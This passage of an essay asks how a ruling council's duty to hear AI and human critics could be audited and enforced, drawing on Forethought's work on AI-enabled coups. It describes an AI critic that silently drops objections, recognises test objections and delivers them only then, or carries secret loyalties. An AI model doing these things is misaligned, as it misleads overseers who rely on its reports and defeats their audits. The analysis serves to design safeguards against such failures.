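Writing a full list takes a lot of work, so the council might prefer a spot check. Outsiders would send 20 prepared objections through the AI system that collects criticism for the council and see whether all of them arrived. If the system drops each objection with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of losing at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)²⁰. A system that drops 10% of objections would fail the check 88% of the time. One that drops 2% would fail only 33% of the time, and the outsiders would need about 149 objections to have a 95% chance of catching it.

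A missing objection also doesn't show bad intent. The critic in the audit missed one of the 28 objections that posed no threat to the council. At that error rate, a system nobody had tampered with would still miss at least one objection in a spot check of 20 about half the time. The outsiders would therefore have to look at which objections disappeared as well as how many.

The formula overstates the chance of catching a system that chooses what to drop. If the system delivers everything except the argument that the veto should expire, it will pass every spot check that doesn't include that argument, however many objections the outsiders send. It might also recognise prepared objections as a test and deliver all of them.

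### Whether human critics are any better

Defenders of AI critics can reply that human critics censor themselves too, as George Ball did to keep his place among Johnson's advisers. Nobody could have rerun Ball's meetings under different conditions to find out what he was holding back, but auditors can repeat an AI critic's hearing, change one instruction at a time, compare the answers with another model's, and log everything. A rule that required all this would make some kinds of sanitizing much harder to hide than a human adviser's self-censorship.

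Rerunning the AI critic is most useful when it omits objections at random. If it raises an objection only half the time, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one of ten runs will include it. Rerunning won't recover an objection that training has removed altogether, but a different developer's model might raise it, unless that model has the same gap. Human critics with different lives will usually hold back different things, although people who all fear the same council may keep quiet about the same subject.

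Comparisons and logs help only if auditors test the same model the council consulted, with the same instructions, and nobody can edit the logs first. Whether these conditions are met depends partly on who controls the model. If the council audits its own critic using its own copy of the records, outsiders have little reason to trust the result.

The audit also needs people who are free to write the list. Suppose the people with the 40 objections depend on the council for their jobs and safety. They list the 28 harmless objections, but of the 12 about power they dare to list only the three that the AI critic also raises. The critic then scores 30 out of 31, or 97%, overall and 100% on objections to the council's power. It would pass the audit as nearly complete because people were afraid to list the nine objections about power that it omits.

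Auditors could partly avoid this problem by taking objections from books and constitutional debates that predate the council, since the people who made those objections had no reason to fear it. These sources would provide the general case against permanent vetoes, but they would not identify a flaw in the charter that only someone living under it would notice.

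## What could make the requirement bind a ruling group

An audit of the council's AI critic is of little use unless people outside the council keep the records and can list their objections without fear. A rule that only requires someone to argue against the veto leaves both matters to the council. A more careful rule would also settle who picks the critics, how the council must respond to their objections, and what happens if it doesn't. These details can prevent many of the failures of past critics, but they don't stop the council from repealing the rule.

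### Choosing critics and protecting them

President Johnson made George Ball his devil's advocate and could have dropped him at any time. A council that appoints its own critics will tend to pick people it can tolerate, and critics who want to keep the job will try not to antagonize it. The obvious remedy is to let somebody else appoint them. A public lottery could select a panel of citizens, who would hire the critics for a fixed term and have the sole right to dismiss them. The council could still tamper with the lottery, but outsiders can check a public draw more easily than a private choice. A budget fixed in advance would also make it harder for the council to leave the critics' posts empty, as the Wanli emperor did with his censors.

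Critics from outside have no place in the group to lose, so they have less reason to hold back to keep their influence. They also know less about the council's reasoning, so they would need the documents and staff that Alexander George wanted every advocate to have. Above all, they must be able to leave safely. A critic can be blunt if home is a country beyond the council's reach, but no such country exists if the council rules everywhere. The critics could publish all their objections under one name so that the council wouldn't know whom to punish, though it might punish the whole panel.

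### Holding the model

If the critic is an AI system, whoever controls the model can sanitize its dissent without dismissing anyone. Forethought proposes several measures to stop senior people in an AI company from giving a model secret loyalties, most of which would also suit an AI critic. Separate teams would handle different stages of development, several people would review the code, and outside auditors would examine the training data and the model's internal workings. Engineers would then compute a digital fingerprint, a short string of characters, from the finished model's weights and store it in several safe places. Changing the weights changes the fingerprint, so outsiders can detect tampering by regularly recomputing it.

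A matching fingerprint shows only that the critic is still the model the auditors approved. It will match even if the auditors missed a secret loyalty. It also doesn't cover the instructions people give the model, which can suppress objections without changing its weights. Outsiders would therefore have to run the critic themselves, write its instructions and log every session. They could also abuse this role, for example by telling the critic to attack one council member and spare another, but the council can expose such abuse if it gets a full copy of the log.

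### Why listening isn't enough

The philosopher Helen Longino studies how criticism makes scientific knowledge more than a set of personal opinions, an idea that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002) traces back to Mill and others. Data never settle a theory on their own, because scientists need background assumptions to connect the two. Longino, in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, argues that criticism from people with different points of view keeps those assumptions in check if the community meets four conditions:

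- It has publicly recognized forums for criticism.
- It takes up criticism. It "must not merely tolerate dissent", and its beliefs must change over time in response.
- It has public standards that critics can appeal to.
- Its members have equal intellectual authority, so that agreement comes from argument and not from political or economic power.

A duty to answer critics in writing constrains a ruling council more than a duty to listen to them. Suppose a critic asks the council whether it would accept someone else holding a permanent veto. If the members only have to listen, they can thank the critic and move on. A written answer commits them to a position. If they write "yes", a rival can ask for the veto. If they write "no", they have to explain what makes them different, and the critic can attack the explanation.

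Written answers can still be empty. The State Department's reply to Thomas Boyatt's dissent message only acknowledged receipt, and the council's AI adviser could write a fluent rebuttal of anything in seconds. Someone other than the council therefore has to judge whether a reply addresses the objection, and a council member should have to sign the reply and take follow-up questions. Even these measures fall short of Longino's second condition. If the council gives decent answers to 200 objections over ten years but never changes a clause, each answer may comply with the rule, but the criticism is probably having no effect.

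The council also can't answer every objection. An AI critic could write a thousand overnight, and the council would need nearly three years to answer them at one a day. Longino thinks a community only has to respond to criticism that bears on its goals. But she also thinks those goals should be open to criticism, and Lari (2024), in *What counts as relevant criticism?*, points out that these two principles conflict. He gives the example of feminist economists who object that mainstream economics pursues too narrow a kind of knowledge. Mainstream economists could ignore this objection under the first principle because it doesn't help them reach their existing goals, but the second principle requires them to reply.

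The same conflict would let the council avoid answering some critics. If its goal is to protect the charter from demagogues, it has to answer a critic who finds a loophole in the veto, but not one who thinks it shouldn't have a veto. Lari's solution is to separate discussion within a field from discussion about the field, where critics can appeal to more general goals than the community's own. The dissent rule could state a more general goal at the start, such as a charter that the people living under it could reasonably accept, and require the council to answer any serious objection based on that goal.

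A council that can't dismiss an objection as irrelevant may try to disqualify the person making it. Longino's conditions seem to require scientists to welcome even racist colleagues for the sake of diversity, and philosophers often reply that such people can be excluded because they don't respond to criticism. Hicks, in *Pernicious diversity, neutrality, and right values*, thinks this reply misses the point about Nazi scientists, whom others may marginalize simply because their moral views are odious. The council could abuse either test by calling a persistent critic unresponsive or an opponent of the veto odious, so the citizens' panel would have to apply whichever test is used.

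### Publication and delay

A ruling group can't meet Longino's fourth condition, which requires equal standing for critics, because the group holds all the power. Publication and delay are partial substitutes for equal standing.

If the council publishes both the objections and its replies, readers can check any claim that the veto survived a searching critique. They can see what the critics asked and whether the council answered. Publication also helps later critics, who can start from the weakest reply.

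A right to delay decisions gives the critics a way to make the council answer them. Without it, the council can ignore them without consequence. An officer raised a similar problem with the founders of the Dissent Channel, complaining that nobody would have to act on the messages. An unlimited right to delay, however, would give the critics a permanent veto. A time limit prevents this, but a stubborn council could still wait for the limit to expire.

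### Hearing critics before anyone takes a position

Having to justify a decision can also make people defensive. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people for their views on four disputed policies, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some participants thought their answers were anonymous. Others expected to defend them to another participant, whom the researchers described as liberal, as conservative, or not at all. Some participants wrote down their thoughts before stating a position, and others afterwards. The researchers scored the thoughts on how many sides of the issue they considered and how well they connected those sides.

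The results supported the researchers' three predictions. People who knew the listener's views shifted their own towards them. People who didn't know those views and hadn't yet taken a position thought in more complex and self-critical ways. People who had already taken a position put most of their effort into justifying it. Tetlock and Mellers (2011) similarly warn in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* that accountability sometimes makes people more defensive and more committed to a failing course.

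Philip Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement. The kind that does requires people to know, before they decide, that they will have to answer to an audience they respect and whose views they don't know. An AI critic told to object can't be that audience, because everyone knows it will object. A panel drawn by lot could fill that role if the council respected it.

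This suggests a hearing in which the members question the critics first, write down their views privately, and only then debate and publish. It is too late to follow that order for the veto clause, because the council has already drafted it and believes in it. The council could set the draft aside and start again from the problem of demagogues, or let people who had no part in the drafting judge the objections. Neither would fully undo the council's commitment to the clause. The experiment also measured how complex people's thinking was, which doesn't guarantee a good rule.

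### A weak rule and a strong one

Under a weak version of the rule, the council appoints an AI critic and reads a summary of its criticism. For example, the critic writes forty pages on Monday, an aide cuts them to two, and the council adopts the veto on Friday. This still has some value because the critic might catch drafting errors or make it easier for a member with private doubts to speak.

Under a strong version, the citizens' panel holds the critic and sends the council its twenty most serious objections. The council has thirty days to reply in public, and the critics can respond. If the panel finds that an objection has no real answer, the veto can't take effect until the council provides one, for up to a year. (The numbers are only illustrations.)

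Suppose the panel objects that later generations could never undo the veto, and the council replies that it will use the power wisely. The panel finds that this doesn't answer the objection, which concerns people who will live long after the current members. The council can then add an expiry date, give a real argument for permanence, or wait out the year while the public record shows that it failed to answer.

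| Failure | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| The hearing eases consciences and changes nothing | Doesn't stop it | Makes it harder, because anyone can compare objections with replies |
| The council ignores an objection | Doesn't stop it | Makes silence costly for up to a year |
| The critic lacks money, staff or computing power | Doesn't stop it | Stops it if the budget is outside the council's control |
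| The council punishes the critic | It can't hurt the AI, but can retrain or replace it | Protects the critics only if they have somewhere safe to go |
| Someone sanitizes the dissent | Doesn't stop it | Makes it much harder, though gaps from training may remain |
| Criticism comes after members have committed themselves | Doesn't stop it | Stops it only if the hearing comes before the draft |
| The council weakens or repeals the rule | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it |

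### The enforcement problem

The strong version depends at every step on people whom the council can't overrule. The panel has to be able to delay the clause, and outsiders have to keep the critic running when the council wants it switched off. But a ruling group, by definition, doesn't need anyone's consent, so a council that others can force to follow the rule isn't quite a ruling group. Without that enforcement, the council may adopt the rule and then drop it when the first awkward objection arrives.

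Rulers with absolute power can't bind themselves, because they can change any rule that restricts them or break it without punishment. Political theorists have long made this argument about dictators, and Barros's *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship* traces it to Jean Bodin and Thomas Hobbes. A dissent requirement can therefore bind a ruling group only if some power remains outside the group or the group has a reason to keep the rule without being forced to.

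### Adopting the rule early

People who don't yet know who will hold power have good reason to want critics for whoever does. Forethought makes this argument for protections against coups. It thinks even the most powerful leaders should support them from behind a "veil of ignorance", choosing without knowing their own future position. Before the five members formed their council, each could have feared being ruled by the others, so they might all have accepted a strong requirement for dissent then.

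Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards while seizing power. It expects safeguards to be harder to remove when people have justified them well and they take few resources to operate. Laws are also harder to remove than a company's internal policies, though harder to establish. A dissent rule that delayed every minor decision would probably be among the first safeguards removed. A rule that applied only to permanent clauses and new powers for the council would be easier to defend.

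A leader might also dismantle the rule gradually. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, described this pattern in an interview with Filan, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. An elected leader fills the courts and the legislature with supporters and changes one law after another until no check is left, with no clear moment when that happened. The council could weaken the rule in the same way by shortening the time for objections, then choosing a friendlier panel, then making the replies confidential.

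Fixed public deadlines would make this harder to do quietly. Davidson cites Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that military coups succeed by making soldiers expect everyone else to go along. A minority can win even if most soldiers privately object, because none of them knows how many others do. When the council misses a published deadline, everyone can see it and knows that others can too, which makes it easier to resist together. But this helps only while the council still needs soldiers, officials and engineers. Once AI systems have replaced them, everyone may know that the council broke the rule but be unable to do anything about it.

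### Splitting control

Chile's military dictatorship (1973–1990) is the best evidence that unelected rulers can bind themselves. Barros, who read the secret minutes of the junta's meetings, found that the commanders of the navy, air force and national police retained real power, although the regime is usually described as General Augusto Pinochet's personal rule. Each commander had his own force, and the junta had to make laws unanimously. When Pinochet tried to take over both executive and legislative power, the navy and air force commanders stopped him. The junta's 1980 constitution created institutions that kept the junta from dictating the result of a plebiscite in 1988. Pinochet lost the vote, and civilian government returned in 1990.

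In these disputes, the commanders mainly wanted to restrain Pinochet, not themselves. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) reports the historian Jens Arup Seip's objection that political actors try to restrain others but never themselves. Elster finds this too stark, but closer to the truth than his own earlier view of constitutions as a form of self-restraint. That is fairly good news for the council, because each member can support a strict rule to restrain the other four.

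It helps much less with the veto clause. Barros also found that before the constitution, nothing checked the junta when its members agreed, and the courts failed to protect people from the mass repression that followed the coup. All five council members want the veto, so none of them has a reason to use the rule against the others. Protecting people outside the group requires giving outsiders some of the power, because splitting it within the group only protects members from each other.

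Forethought suggests that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent companies, that contracts let each side block especially dangerous projects, and that no single person control enough military AI to stage a coup. For the critic, two AI companies and the citizens' panel could act as custodians, and any change to the model would require the consent of all three.

It matters that all the custodians must agree to change the critic. Suppose there are three, and each would give in to pressure from the council 20% of the time (an invented figure). If they decide independently, all three would give in only 0.8% of the time, but at least one would give in 48.8% of the time. Three custodians would therefore be worse than one if any of them could change the critic alone. Even when all must agree, three offer little more protection than one if the same threat works on all of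 them at once. Custodians who have only a password are also in a much weaker position than Chile's commanders, who could resist Pinochet partly because they had troops.

### AI systems that refuse to weaken criticism

AI systems could do the work of officials like those whose protests made the Wanli emperor give way over his heir. But developers could also train these systems to refuse some orders, as officials can. Forethought recommends training AI systems to refuse to help anyone insert secret loyalties or get around security measures, and having them alert independent people if someone asks for help with a coup. Developers could add a rule against secretly weakening criticism. The council's systems would then refuse to cut an objection from a summary without marking the cut, or to train a milder critic and present it as the old one.

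Current models are a poor guide to how well this would work, because most of those Jalal-Kamali tested rarely or never resisted an instruction to keep their concerns to themselves. Later training can also remove behavior that earlier training instilled. Forethought acknowledges that any further training could produce a model that breaks its original rules, and that developers need more research on preventing this. If AI systems did the engineering, they could refuse to retrain the model, but only if someone had built in that refusal before the council took control. An alert would also be useless if everyone who received it answered to the council.

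Even a perfectly reliable system would have to decide which of the council's conflicting orders to follow. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses tells his crew to tie him to the mast before they pass the Sirens and to ignore him if he begs for release. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks how the crew know which Ulysses to trust. Their case is easy because he warned them that the song would distort his judgement, and the danger ends once they have sailed past. Suppose the council tells its AI systems in March to protect the critics whatever it says later, and in September tells them to stop. The council may have given in to temptation, or it may have learned that the critics were taking bribes.

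Making the March order impossible to change would be a mistake, because a permanent dissent rule would have the same fault as the permanent veto. Elster's chapter on constitutions in *Ulysses Unbound* quotes Spinoza on the Persian kings in the Book of Daniel, who couldn't repeal their own laws. King Darius's courtiers persuade him to sign a decree that later forces him to throw Daniel to the lions, although he spends the day trying to save Daniel.

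A better instruction would let the council repeal the rule, but only through the rule's own procedure. The critics could object, the council would have to answer them, and the repeal would take effect a year later. The AI systems would then only have to check whether the council had followed these steps, not judge whether the March council was wiser than the September one. They should also do no more than refuse, because a system that took power from the council to protect the critics would itself become a ruler with nobody to criticise it.

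### Preventing the concentration of power

The most reliable answer is to keep any small group from gaining this much power. Forethought recommends sharing advanced AI capabilities among many independent organisations, keeping legislatures and outside auditors informed about what AI companies are doing, and avoiding a single centralised AI project unless other dangers require one. If this works, critics of the council will have courts, employers, newspapers and other countries to turn to, so they won't have to rely on the council to keep a promise.

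Sharing capabilities also has risks, because terrorists or hostile states may obtain them. Forethought would therefore keep military capabilities from spreading widely but have several government bodies oversee them. Efforts to prevent a concentration of power may also fail, and a dissent rule adopted early would then be better than nothing. But a good dissent rule is not a good reason to accept a concentration of power, since the people who gain the power can discard the rule.

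### Would a sincere council keep the rule anyway?

Someone might object that this argument treats the council as an opponent. If its members sincerely want to know whether the veto is right, they benefit from strong critics even when they are free to ignore them, so they would keep the rule because it is useful. Tetlock's experiment gives this view some support. His participants expected nothing worse than an awkward conversation with a stranger, yet that expectation changed how they thought. People may therefore think more carefully when they know they will face an audience, even if they have nothing to fear from it.

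The objection is right about councils that stay sincere. For them, a voluntary rule would do nearly as much as a binding one, and even a flawed rule would be worth having. The objection is weaker where sincere people deceive themselves, which is the more common problem. A council that has grown attached to its veto will believe that this particular critic is unreasonable, or that this particular delay is dangerous, and waive the rule without thinking that it is escaping criticism. It would be most likely to do this for clauses that increase its own power. Sincerity can also fade, as when Emperor Taizong rewarded Wei Zheng for defying him but turned against him after Wei's death.

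A council that trusts its own sincerity could test it now by letting an outside panel control the critic and agreeing that any repeal of the rule will take a year. If the council remains sincere, it will lose little by doing this. Refusing wouldn't prove bad faith, because the members might reasonably fear that a rival would take over the panel or misuse the delay. They could then propose a different panel or a shorter delay. If they reject every panel they don't control and won't wait even thirty days before adopting a clause meant to be permanent, outsiders have good reason to doubt that they want their sincerity tested.
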